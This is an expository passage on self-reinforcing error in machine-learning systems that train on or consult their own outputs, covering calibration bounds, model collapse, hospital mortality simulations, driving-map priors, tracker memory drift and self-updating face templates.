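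The answer depends on a property that Taori and Hashimoto (2022) called consistent calibration in the preprint of *Data Feedback Loops* and renamed uniform faithfulness in the published version. A learning method has this property, with an error of at most δ, if the share its models predict stays within δ of the share in their training labels, on average over training runs. This must hold whatever the labels are, including when they are wrong. If 10 per cent of the training images say "pedestrian" and δ is 2 percentage points, the model will label between 8 and 12 per cent of new images that way. (This is different from the calibration of individual scores described earlier.)

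Provided that δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the model's share can never be further from the truth than

((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × δ

where δ is the calibration error at the initial size of the dataset. If the model supplies 80 per cent of the new labels, the factor is 5. If it supplies half, the factor is 2.

The formula comes from finding the point where the drift stops. Let *b* be the gap between the training set's share and the true share. The model can add an error of up to δ, so its predictions are off by at most *b* + δ. In the next batch, the *m* human labels have no gap and the *k* model labels have a gap of *b* + δ, so the average gap is *k*(*b* + δ) / (*m* + *k*). The new batch makes the training set worse as long as this average exceeds *b*. The drift stops when the two are equal, which happens when *b* is *k*δ/*m*. Adding the model's own error of δ gives the formula.

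If δ is 2 points and models supply 80 per cent of the labels, the training set can drift by at most 8 points and the model by at most 10. Reaching these limits takes a long time because the old labels dilute the new ones. If the developer starts with 50,000 images and adds 5,000 a round, a more detailed version of the bound limits the drift to about 2.4 times δ after 80 rounds.

When *m* is zero, the formula divides by zero. The detailed bound still applies, but it grows without limit, with the logarithm of the dataset's size. By the time the dataset has grown tenfold, the model may have drifted by about 3.3 times δ. The original human labels slow this growth but cannot stop it, because every new batch comes from the model.

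### What the share leaves out

False positives and misses offset each other in the share of images labelled "pedestrian present". Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, and the model misses 40 of them but reports pedestrians in 40 empty images. It labels 100 images "present", which is the correct share, even though 40 per cent of those labels are false. The bound can therefore hold while false positives accumulate, as long as misses accumulate too. In the tree experiment, false positives and misses moved in opposite directions, so the share would have fallen quickly and hidden the errors that persisted.

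The net figure still gives a minimum for the share of false positives. If a model labels 15 per cent of images "present" and the true share is 10 per cent, at least 5 per cent of all images must be false positives.

Taori and Hashimoto's theorem also allows statistics that depend on the image. A fleet operator could count only the "present" labels on images that are really empty. The true value of that statistic is zero, so any drift consists of false positives. In the earlier example, a detector reported a pedestrian in 0.5 per cent of empty frames. If its training method met the calibration condition for this statistic with a δ of 0.5 points, false positives could never exceed 2.5 per cent of all frames when models supply 80 per cent of the labels. But somebody has to know which frames are empty, at least in a sample. Even then, the bound applies to the average over all frames, so the detector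 could still be wrong at one bus shelter every sunny afternoon.

### Why the likeliest label amplifies

A small δ keeps the whole process stable. Taori and Hashimoto use photographs of women who work in hospitals to explain what makes δ large. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the most likely label will label every one of them "nurse". If the developer adds as many machine-labelled photographs as there were originally, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 per cent, so the next model trains on data that favours "nurse" even more.

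A model that samples its labels would answer "nurse" for a random two-thirds of the photographs and "doctor" for the rest. The share of "nurse" labels in the training set then stays at 67 per cent, however many machine labels the developer adds. But sampling is right only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always answering "nurse".

The direction of the drift depends on the detector's threshold. Suppose 40 per cent of the dark upright shapes at bus shelters are people, and the detector cannot tell them from shadows. With a threshold of 0.5 it labels all the shapes "empty", and the database accumulates missed pedestrians. Designers who worry about hitting someone might lower the threshold to 0.3. The detector then labels all the shapes "pedestrian", and 60 per cent of those labels are false. Once the training set has as many machine labels as human ones, 70 per cent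 of such shapes in it are labelled "pedestrian". A detector trained on that set would score them at about 0.7, and would still label them "pedestrian" if the threshold were moved back to 0.5.

Ordinary image classifiers pick the most likely label, but some still behave like samplers. Taori and Hashimoto draw on a conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal about networks that fit their training data perfectly. Roughly, such a network has memorised individual pictures, so a new photograph gets the label of whichever training pictures it resembles. If two-thirds of a group of similar training pictures are labelled "nurse", about two-thirds of new photographs like them will get that label.

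This is compatible with the work of Arazo and colleagues, who treated close fitting of wrong labels as the problem to solve, because the two papers measure different things. Arazo and colleagues counted wrong answers on individual images, which become more common when a network fits the errors. Taori and Hashimoto tracked the overall share, which a network can preserve because it reproduces the errors along with everything else. A stable share does little to help an operator remove a phantom pedestrian from the verge.

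### Two image experiments

Taori and Hashimoto ran the process on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images, adjusted so that half of them showed dogs. They began with 50,000 images and added 5,000 each round. The share of images that the model labelled "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Both increases were well within the bound.

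As the dataset grew tenfold over 90 rounds, accuracy also rose, by 1.6 points with 80 per cent model labels and by 2.4 points with 50 per cent. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the drift. The growth of the dataset also helped to keep the drift small. When the researchers trained each new model on a random sample of only 50,000 images, the dog share rose further, closer to the bound but still below it.

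Their second experiment was much less stable. It used imSitu, a collection of photographs of people doing things, for which a model has to name both the activity and the people or objects involved. The researchers selected activities for which about 70 per cent of the labels were female. The first model, trained entirely on human labels, predicted "female" for 90 per cent of these images, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent when models supplied 80 per cent of the labels, and 95 per cent when they supplied half.

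With a δ of 20 points, the bound allows a drift of 40 or even 100 points, so it rules nothing out. A large gap in the first model is still a warning, because it appears before any machine labels enter the data. In this case, the first model's 20-point gap caused most of the damage, and the loop added 5 to 7 points. The increase occurred even when humans labeled half of each batch.

Activities with mostly male labels drifted the other way, becoming more male. If the researchers had tracked only one share for the whole collection, the two drifts would have partly cancelled out. Similarly, a detection database could gain phantom pedestrians at bus shelters and lose real ones at crossings while its total count stayed about right.

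Both experiments satisfy the model's assumptions, but a real fleet would violate some of them. Taori and Hashimoto hold the source of images fixed, whereas cars that save extra footage wherever the database lists a pedestrian change which images are collected. They also assume that a single model supplies a constant proportion of the labels, though they note that this proportion may grow quickly as people come to rely on such systems. Finally, they assume that the model doesn't influence human labels. This assumption fails in the hospital simulations in the next section, where the model's alarms change what doctors record.

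### Training on generated data

The same process applies when a model generates the whole example instead of just the label. Taori and Hashimoto tested this by having GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences. They started with 20,000 human completions, and in each round they added 1,000 more human completions and 4,000 generated by the current model. They compared beam search, which looks for the most probable completion, with nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the likely candidates.

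One measure was the number of quotation marks, because repetitive output tended to be full of them. Human completions contained 0.1 on average. With beam search, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This exceeded the theoretical bound because beam search does not meet the calibration condition. With nucleus sampling, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Deliberately overfitting the model reduced the final figure for beam search to 0.8, but the overfitted model copied more than twice as many five-word sequences from its training data.

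Researchers use the term model collapse for a more general decline in models that train on the output of earlier ones. They claim that each generation loses some of the variety in the original data, starting with whatever is rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, and each image a generator makes has the same one-in-1,000 chance of showing one. If it makes 1,000 images for its successor, the chance that none of them shows a wheelchair is 37 per cent. In that case, a successor trained only on those images would have no examples of wheelchairs to learn from, and neither would later models trained the same way.

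The result changes if the developer keeps the original images and adds the generated ones. The wheelchair images stay in the training set, and the data behave much like the urn in the policing model when both regions have the same crime rate. The share of images showing wheelchairs drifts at first and then settles. In a small set it can settle almost anywhere, but in a set that starts with 50,000 images, 50 of them showing wheelchairs, it will nearly always settle between 0.07 and 0.13 per cent.

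Much of the dispute over model collapse is therefore about which assumptions fit real training. Kolt and colleagues (2025) report that large amounts of synthetic data can degrade a model in some circumstances, but also that such data have been central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. These findings are compatible because developers can keep their human data and, in subjects like mathematics, check a generated solution before training on it. Images of the open world rarely come with correct labels to check against.

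Keeping the original data in the training set helps less against false positives than against the loss of rare objects. Kim and Moghimi kept their human-labelled images in the training set throughout, but the confident false positives persisted. The wheelchair example assumed a perfect generator, whose only errors came from random sampling. A detector's errors with shadows are systematic, and the original images correct them only if they include enough similar shadows with the right label.

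Such errors could also enter through captions. Models that take images and text often learn from captions written by another model, and these may mention a fork beside a plate when there is no fork. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* lists the closest parallel in detection, "hallucinated boxes", among the faults of machine-made labels. A model trained on many captions with invented forks would probably mention forks more often, but this is an inference from the results on labels. A direct test would train one model on the captions as written and another on the same captions with the invented objects removed, then count the invented objects in each model's output.

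### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

One error of this kind can be traced outside the laboratory, though it involves text. Software that digitises old journals is a perception system, since it has to find the words in a picture of a page. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* describes how the software engineer Alexander Magazinov found that this meaningless phrase probably originated in two papers from the 1950s. The software had apparently read straight across two columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. Magazinov suspected that the digitised text then entered the training data for language models.

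Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) investigated that suspicion in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* and traced the phrase to training data. They call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce and that is almost impossible to remove. According to Gizmodo's *A scanning error created a fake science term*, they prompted AI models with excerpts from the original papers and concluded that AI had replicated the error across the web.

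The phrase has also reached the scientific literature. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that nearly two dozen articles used it or a close variant, including one from 2024. Reviewers and editors at several journals missed it, and the publisher Elsevier defended its use. If later models train on those articles, the error returns to the training data.

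That last part is the hardest to prove, because the phrase has another possible source. Gizmodo reports that the recent papers first came from Iran, and that the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique, so a mistranslation could produce the phrase without a language model. The case is good evidence that a machine's misreading can remain in stored text for decades and reappear in the output of later models, but weaker evidence that this output produced the new articles. To establish that, someone would have to find out how each author came to use the phrase.

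## False positives that become the recorded truth: hospital simulations

In a simulation, researchers know the right label for every case and can run the same data with and without the feedback loop. Nobody can do this for "vegetative electron microscopy" by rerunning its history without language models to see whether the phrase would have spread anyway. Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated a hospital this way in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020) and *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their models predict deaths from hospital records and do not detect objects in images, but the two studies are the closest anyone has come to measuring a false-positive loop from end to end.

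### How a false alarm becomes a recorded death

The loop starts with the self-fulfilling prediction described earlier. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, so the doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies. Engineers later retrain the model on a hospital record that makes the prediction look correct. But when the model wrongly predicts survival, the doctors continue treatment, the patient dies anyway, and retraining on the recorded death corrects the error.

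The simulations reduce this story to a rule for the recorded label:

- if the patient really died, the record shows a death;
- if the patient really survived but the model predicted death, the record shows a death with probability *p*;
- otherwise, the record shows survival.

The propagation probability *p* is the chance that a false alarm leads to a false record. It is 0.5 if doctors ignore half of the false alarms, or if they follow all of them but half of the patients survive. Most runs in the 2022 study use the worst case, *p* = 1, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death.

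The same rule describes the shadow at the bus shelter. When the model outputs yes, the patient's label changes from no to yes, but the heart rate and blood tests stay the same, just as the shadow's pixels do. A fleet that stores every detection without review also has a *p* of 1.

The records came from MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care data from a hospital in Boston. The 2022 study used about 31,000 samples with 48 features each, and the model predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. Adam and colleagues trained it on patients from 1996 to 1998 and then updated it every year from 1999 to 2019. They repeated some of the experiments on income and credit-risk data, where the rule is purely artificial because predicting that someone has a high income doesn't raise their income.

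About 10 per cent of the intensive-care patients died, or 100 in every 1,000. Many of the runs used a false positive rate of 20 per cent, at which the model wrongly flags 180 of the 900 survivors. If *p* is 1, the hospital records 280 deaths, of which 180 are false. A real hospital would surely notice that its death rate had nearly tripled, so these runs are better evidence of how the loop works than of how quickly it would develop in practice.

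### Why the usual measure missed it

In the 2020 study, a model retrained every year on correct labels did much better than one trained on the first two years and never updated. When the feedback loop was running, the model that was never updated did better.

The AUC, the measure medical researchers commonly use, did not always show the damage. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient who died higher than a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When Adam and colleagues updated a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) 50 times, its AUC stayed stable while its false positive rate kept rising. Retraining had moved the boundary between "will die" and "will survive" without much changing how the model ranked the patients.

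They had tried to prevent this by resetting the threshold after each update to keep the false positive rate at 20 per cent. But they had to set it on data that included the false deaths, as a real hospital would. Suppose the hospital has recorded the 180 wrongly flagged survivors as deaths. Only 720 recorded survivors remain, and the model flagged none of them, so its false positive rate appears to be zero. If engineers choose a threshold that flags 20 per cent of the recorded survivors, it will flag another 144. If the model ranks the patients in the same order as before, the true rate is 324 out of 900, or 36 per cent. The study also used the original training data to set the threshold, which slows this increase. Leaving the threshold unchanged made the problem worse.

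A "silent trial", in which a hospital runs a model without showing doctors its predictions, would not reveal the loop either, because unseen predictions cannot change treatment.

### Thresholds and doctors who disagree

Engineers often choose the threshold with the best F1 score. That threshold gave a false positive rate of 0.19 on the intensive-care data, 0.12 on the income data, and 0.36 on the credit data. For the intensive-care model, a stricter threshold with a false positive rate of 0.09 had a slightly lower F1 score at first but produced a better model on average after 2002. For the largest network tested, even the F1 score ended up higher.

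Adam and colleagues therefore suggest simulating several updates on past data and comparing thresholds by their average performance across those updates. If there is too little data for that, they recommend the threshold with the lowest false positive rate among those doctors consider acceptable.

Having people correct the errors worked better than a stricter threshold. The researchers compared two models, one with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a *p* of 0.5, and the other with a rate of 0.1 and a *p* of 1. At the first update, both produced about the same number of false deaths, but the first model deteriorated considerably less. A stricter threshold removes the borderline errors and keeps the confident ones, whereas the simulated corrections removed half of all errors at random. In the fleet, half of the bus-shelter shadows would then enter the training set with the right label, and the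 next detector could learn from them.

The 2020 study varied how often doctors followed the model. When they did so 50 to 90 per cent of the time instead of always, the false positive rate rose more slowly. The doctors' own false positive rate mattered much less than the model's.

In another version, the simulated doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate increased. This helped with one type of model but not with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The simulation measured the rate on the original training data, where the random forest's rate fell because its threshold had risen. The doctors therefore trusted it more while it was getting worse on new patients.

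### Models that fit the errors too well

Larger networks can fit their training data more closely, including the false labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1, model size made no clear difference. At 0.2, the logistic regression deteriorated far less than the deeper networks. Without the loop, the largest network did better than the logistic regression once it had data up to about 2002. Engineers who compared models on clean data could therefore easily choose the one that the loop would damage most.

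Two standard ways of keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely helped substantially. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout worked slightly better. Both also improved the initial model, so there is little downside to using them even where no loop exists.

### How quickly false labels build up

The 2022 study gives a formula for the expected share of corrupted records when the hospital keeps all its data. Let *N*₀ be the number of original records, *N* the number of new records by the end of the period, *N*⁻ the number of those that show survival, and γ the false positive rate. If *f* is the fraction of the new records collected so far, then

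corrupted records = *f* × *N*⁻ × γ / (1 − γ)

corrupted share = corrupted records / (*N*₀ + *f* × *N*)

The division by 1 − γ is necessary because *N*⁻ already excludes survivors falsely recorded as dead. Suppose 16,000 of 20,000 new records show survival and the false positive rate is 10 per cent. Those 16,000 are the 90 per cent of real survivors whom the model did not flag, so there were about 17,778 survivors, and the record lists about 1,778 of them as dead.

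| | Halfway update | Last update | New records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the training set | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Corrupted records | 889 | 1,778 | 1,778 |
| Corrupted share | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The errors that make up this 5.9 per cent are all among the recorded deaths. Only 4,000 of the new records show a death, so 44 per cent of those deaths are false. The formula keeps the false positive rate at 10 per cent. If the rate rises as the model deteriorates, the later batches will contain more errors than the table shows.

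The last column shows the results for a sliding window, which drops old records as new ones arrive. Once the original 10,000 records are gone, nothing dilutes the errors. In the experiments, frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones when the hospital kept all its data, but they did clearly more harm with a sliding window. The 2020 study likewise found that retraining only on the past year was one of the worst methods. Earlier research on data from the same hospital had recommended this method because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008.

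Keeping clean data can even reverse the damage. Adam and colleagues found that performance on a simple artificial dataset fell and then recovered, because correct labels kept arriving along with the false ones. This fits Taori and Hashimoto's bound, in which a steady supply of human labels limits the drift.

### The remedies they compared

Leaving out every new record for which the model had predicted death was the crudest remedy on the intensive-care data, and the most effective. This discards the real deaths that the model predicted correctly, but under the rule it also discards every false death. The remaining deaths are those the model missed, which are the most useful for correcting it. In the 2020 study, however, the method improved the AUC even when no loop was present, so part of its advantage may be specific to this dataset.

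A fleet could not copy this method directly. The hospital records what happened to the patients the model expected to survive, but the fleet's database contains only detections, so deleting every entry that came from the detector would leave it empty. The operator would need labels from people or another sensor for the frames in which the detector reported nothing.

The next best remedy was to reweight the training records using a small set with labels known to be clean. A record gets more weight if learning from it pushes the model in the same direction as the clean set does, and no weight if it pushes the other way. But this slows learning from new data, and when there was no feedback loop, it gave worse results than doing nothing.

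The third method was a correction for the known error rate, adapted from work by the economist Jerry Hausman and his co-authors on survey answers. During training, it replaces the model's score *s* with (1 − γ)*s* + γ, where γ is the false positive rate. If that rate is 0.2, a score of 0.51 becomes 0.608. When the record shows a death, the adjusted score is already closer to 1, so training pushes the model's original score towards 1 about a third less strongly. The correction adds little computation, and Adam and colleagues recommend it wherever a feedback loop is likely, although it helped less on the income data.

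Dropping only the positive records with low scores was less effective. In the 2022 study it helped somewhat, but in the 2020 study it did worse than dropping positive records at random. The method depends on false deaths having lower scores than real ones, but retraining on false deaths raises their scores.

The researchers also tested whether software could find the individual bad records. One method retrained the model without a given record to see whether the model improved. Another, based on Data Shapley, estimated each record's average contribution over many training sets. They compared both with picking the records with the lowest scores. On the income data, all three methods found random label errors better than chance, but errors from the loop were harder to find. Picking the lowest scores worked best. On the credit data, none of the methods found the loop's errors better than chance.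 That dataset covers only 1,000 people, and most of the methods could not find random errors in it either, so some of the failure is due to the data. The intensive-care data were too large to test this way.

Detecting a loop is easier than finding the records it has corrupted. The warning sign in the 2020 study was an apparent improvement in the model, which seemed to predict a larger share of the recorded deaths after the hospital began using it. When the change became detectable depended on the amount of clean data. For a model with an initial false positive rate of 0.05 and 100 training records, a statistical test detected the change after 40 new records, but the false positive rate had already reached 0.254. With 1,000 training records, detection took 440 new records, and the rate was still only 0.051.

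### Evidence from real patients and clinicians

The researchers in these simulations changed labels in old records, so no patient received different care because of a prediction. Research on cardiac arrest suggests that predictions could plausibly change patients' care. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation. Of these, 1,431 died with an uncertain outcome had full treatment continued, mostly because doctors had withdrawn life support after judging that the brain would not recover.

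The researchers asked 38 experts to review these deaths in small groups. In 64 per cent of cases, at least one reviewer thought the patient would have had at least a 1 per cent chance of waking and leaving hospital alive, and in 16 per cent all the reviewers did. But the median estimate was below 1 per cent, and the reviewers agreed on a chance of 10 per cent or more in only 18 cases. Doctors made these prognoses without any AI model. The study shows that deaths after withdrawal of care are unreliable labels, but not that most of them are wrong. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* mentions some patients whose prognoses did prove wrong, who recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawing life support to allow for organ donation.

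Other studies suggest how often clinicians accept a machine's error, which is one part of *p*. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms corrected 63 per cent of an AI system's false positives caused by large benign calcium deposits, 46 per cent of those caused by small ones, and 21 per cent of those caused by benign masses. These percentages are only approximate, because the counts behind them do not match the study's own table of false positives. If the pattern is real, it matters for the simulations, which corrected errors at random, because readers who usually let the same kind of error through would leave the next model few correct examples of it. However, a woman recalled after a false alarm normally has further tests, and a hospital that trained on those results would remove many of the errors.

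*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary work.

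People also make some of the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same one in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who did not see the AI's answer gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47, or 40 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, and the second group's result shows that when doctors agree with a wrong suggestion, the suggestion is not always the cause.

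The wording of a warning can change how readily people accept an AI's errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified images of dark and light cells with advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong, people who had been told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time misclassified 13 per cent of the images. People given the equivalent statement that it was right 80 per cent of the time misclassified 20 per cent, and people told nothing misclassified 29 per cent.

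These experiments stop once a person has accepted or rejected the machine's answer. To measure the loop, researchers would have to train the next model on the answers and repeat the process. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system close to this, in which an AI marks possible damage in images of the retina, clinicians correct the marks, and the results are used to train the next detector. But the paper leaves the rate at which clinicians confirm false marks to future work. Researchers could measure that rate by having the same people label images with and without AI help, then comparing both sets of labels with the judgement of independent radiologists, as in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026).

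He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, repeated the process with medical images, but without clinicians in the loop. They trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. Each later model saw the same X-rays but learned only from its predecessor's reports. After four rounds, the share of reports that gave false reassurance despite serious disease rose from 13.3 to 40.3 per cent. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20 per cent. As in Kim and Moghimi's tree experiment, the loop mainly produced misses.

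The possible exception is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. By one measure, the share of all X-rays reported as showing it rose from 34 to 95 per cent, which would be a runaway false positive. But in the same paper, detection of pneumothorax fell from 82 to 30 per cent, and 95 per cent of the final reports classified the X-ray as normal. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

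Real hospitals would also have loops that the simulations left out. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* warns that if doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group of patients, the data will make that group look healthier, and later diagnoses may become even less accurate. Correct predictions can corrupt the record too. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research at Mount Sinai in New York on models whose warnings help doctors save patients. The hospital then records a survival where the model predicted a death, and a model retrained on such records may learn that the warning signs are harmless. In a hospital where false alarms added deaths to the record and successful rescues removed them, the overall death rate could stay about the same even as the model became worse at recognising both kinds of patient.

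## Consulting stored detections directly: maps, face galleries and memories

In the hospital simulations, a false record did no harm until engineers retrained the model. A false record can affect a system much sooner if the system consults stored detections while it runs, because a stored entry can change its prior immediately.

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

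odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the sensor data are if the object is there than if it isn't. For example, if the dark shape at the bus shelter is three times as likely to appear in the camera image when a pedestrian is standing there as when no pedestrian is, the strength of the evidence is three.

| Prior probability | Odds before looking | Odds after looking | Probability after looking |
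|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 15% | 15 to 85 | 45 to 85 | 35% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

With a threshold of 0.7, a car that starts from a prior of 1 per cent does not report a pedestrian. If one stored false detection raises the prior to 50 per cent, or to anything above about 44 per cent, a car that records the same image does report one.

How much a single entry should raise the prior depends on how often the entries are right. In the earlier example of a fleet that stored everything its cars reported, only about 15 per cent of entries were right. A car that used 15 per cent as its prior would arrive at a probability of 35 per cent and report nothing. A single stored error therefore does damage mainly when the system gives entries more weight than their accuracy justifies.

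The error grows if cars write their conclusions back to the database. If the database replaces its 50 per cent with the second car's 75 per cent, the third car reaches 90 per cent and the fourth 96, although all of them saw the same shadow. The next section deals with databases that count such repeats as separate observations. Stored errors have the most influence where the sensor data are ambiguous, because a clear view can correct them. If a car passes at noon and records an image 100 times as likely if the verge is empty, a prior of 50 per cent falls to 1 per cent.

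### Driving maps

The driving systems described here use a neural network that takes the stored map as input alongside the camera images. The network learns during training how closely to follow the map, rather than multiplying odds explicitly.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Map Prior for Autonomous Driving*, designed such a system for a fleet and tested it on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Their map divides a city into tiles, which store features rather than lists of named objects. Features are the intermediate numbers that a network computes from images. A car computes features from its own cameras, downloads the tile for its location and combines the two. It uses the result to draw the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around it, then writes the combined features back to the tile.

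The network's weights stay fixed, and only the tiles change. Xiong and colleagues present this as an advantage, a feedback loop that grows stronger as cars collect more data. In their tests, the overlap between the drawn map and the true one, where 100 is a perfect match, rose from 43.0 to 48.5. At night it rose from 40.4 to 48.1, and for pedestrian crossings at night from 21.2 to 33.8. The tiles helped most when visibility was worst, so a wrong tile would probably do the most harm then too.

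Unlike a database of detections, a tile also changes when a car correctly sees nothing. The update rule is

new tile = (1 − *z*) × old tile + *z* × new features

where *z* lies between 0 and 1. If *z* were always 0.5 and the new features were correct, three passes would leave about 13 per cent of an old error in the tile. If *z* were 0.1, ten passes would still leave 35 per cent. The real decay would be slower, because the new features already depend partly on the old tile.

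The network computes *z* separately for each spot. Xiong and colleagues found that *z* tended to be large where the current view was good, and small at intersections and far from the car. Errors should therefore fade most slowly where cars' views are worst. They warn that fast updates may let poor observations corrupt the map, while slow ones miss real changes to the road. They do not report planting an error in a tile and tracking it from car to car.

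Later work shows how much the stored map can change the result. *CSMapping* (2025) tested one network design, HRMapNet, with three different maps of the same places. The scores are mean average precision, which rises when a network finds more real map elements and falls when it adds false ones. HRMapNet scored 73.0 with its own map (built from past predictions), 81.6 with a new crowdsourced map and 87.2 with the true map.

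None of those maps was wrong on purpose. Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NavMapFusion*, tested that case with a network that reads ordinary road maps from OpenStreetMap. They swapped the correct map for one of a different place:

| Map given to the network | Trained on correct maps only | Trained with 10% wrong maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 26.6 | 24.7 |
| Map of another road in the dataset | 17.8 | 24.0 |

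A similar network that used no map scored 22.4, so the wrong map was worse than none. A map centred on a random point, which might be nowhere near a road, did less harm, scoring 20.1. The network was evidently better at ignoring implausible-looking maps. This makes false-positive loops more worrying, because the errors they store are plausible.

Including some wrong maps in training removed most of the damage but lowered the score by about two points when the map was correct. The score of 24.0 is higher than that of the network without a map. A map of the wrong road cannot contain useful details about the right one, so the extra accuracy presumably came from the training.

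The benefit of a map also depended on distance. Monninger and colleagues found that the map did not change overall accuracy for an area 60 metres long around the car, but improved the score by 57 per cent when the area was 150 metres long. As with the tiles, the map had the most influence where the cameras gave the least evidence against it.

A more direct test of stored false positives comes from Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-PrevPredMap*. Their network reads a detailed road map together with its own earlier predictions, and they damaged the road map in several ways:

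| Road map | Score |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6 |
| Up to 10 false elements added | 85.2 |
| Up to 10 real elements deleted | 82.5 |
| Elements moved separately, by up to 9 metres | 80.3 |
| Whole map moved by up to 9 metres | 74.6 |
| No map | 74.0 |

The false elements lowered the score by only 0.4 points, which suggests that a network can ignore most stored false positives. However, this test is probably easier than a real loop, which stores false crossings in places where something looks like a crossing. A false crossing added at random will usually fall on a stretch of road that looks nothing like one, so the camera image contradicts it.

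This network was also unusually robust because half of its training examples contained neither a road map nor earlier predictions. When Peng and colleagues trained a version that always had a road map, it scored 82.9 with a map and only 16.6 without one. The standard version scored 80.9 with a map and 74.0 without. How much a network depends on its map is therefore largely determined by how engineers train it. *D2HDMap* (2026) similarly shifts its maps during training so that the network tolerates small misalignments on the road.

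Peng and colleagues note that no public benchmark pairs sensor data with genuinely outdated maps. They instead gave the network a mirror image of the true map, and in their examples it still drew the real road. They present this as a stress test and do not claim that it shows the system is robust on real roads.

### Trackers that learn the wrong object

A visual tracker follows one object through a video. Because the object may turn, move into shade or change size, the tracker keeps a memory of the object's appearance, which it fills from its own output. Suppose it is following a cyclist who passes behind a lamp post, and it briefly outlines the post instead. It stores the post as the latest view of the cyclist. In the next frame, the post matches that view better than the cyclist does, so the tracker outlines the post again and stores another copy. The post is easy to match because it doesn't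 move or turn, so the tracker's confidence may well rise after the mistake.

Several recent trackers build on SAM 2, the predecessor of Meta's SAM 3. *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) explains that SAM 2 adds to its memory at every frame and discards the oldest recent entry. If the memory holds six recent frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, a tracker that starts making errors will replace every recent view of the cyclist within a fifth of a second. The paper notes that consulting the memory then reinforces the error, until the tracker follows a different object.

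*SENTRY* (2026) argues that trackers choose what to store based on confidence alone, and identifies this as a key source of drift when the object moves, is blocked from view or has lookalikes nearby. Its method checks each new outline for consistency over time before writing it to memory. This needs no retraining, and it improved the results of the trackers the researchers tested. The check should catch a jump from a moving cyclist to a stationary post, but it might miss a switch to another cyclist riding alongside.

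Another approach prepares the tracker for lookalikes before it mistakes one for the target. SAM 2.1 proposes several outlines for each frame and uses one of them. The tracker in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) compares the chosen outline with the alternatives. If they diverge, an alternative may outline a lookalike, so the tracker saves the frame in a separate part of its memory. The chosen outline is usually still on the right object, so the saved frame shows both the target and the lookalike, with the target correctly outlined. These frames serve much the same purpose as the hard negatives in Meta's data engine. But if the tracker has already switched objects, the saved frame will steer it toward the wrong one.

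(A later section gives a condition under which a tracker's errors stay bounded.)

### Face galleries that update themselves

A face recognition system compares a new image with a stored template, a set of measurements from earlier images of the user. Because people age, grow beards and buy new glasses, many systems update the template with newly accepted images. If such a system accepts the wrong person, it adds measurements of that person's face to the template too.

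Suppose for simplicity that all faces lie along a line. The user's ten stored images are at 0, and the system accepts anything within a distance of 1. The user's sister is usually at 1.2, so the system rejects her. Then, in unusual light, her image falls at 0.95, and the system accepts and stores it.

If the system compares a new face with the nearest stored image, her usual face is now only 0.25 away from one, and she will get in every time. If it compares the face with the average of the template, which has moved only to 0.09, her usual face is still too far away. Three such mistakes would move the average to 0.22, enough to let her in. The user, at 0, would still be well within range and so would not notice the change.

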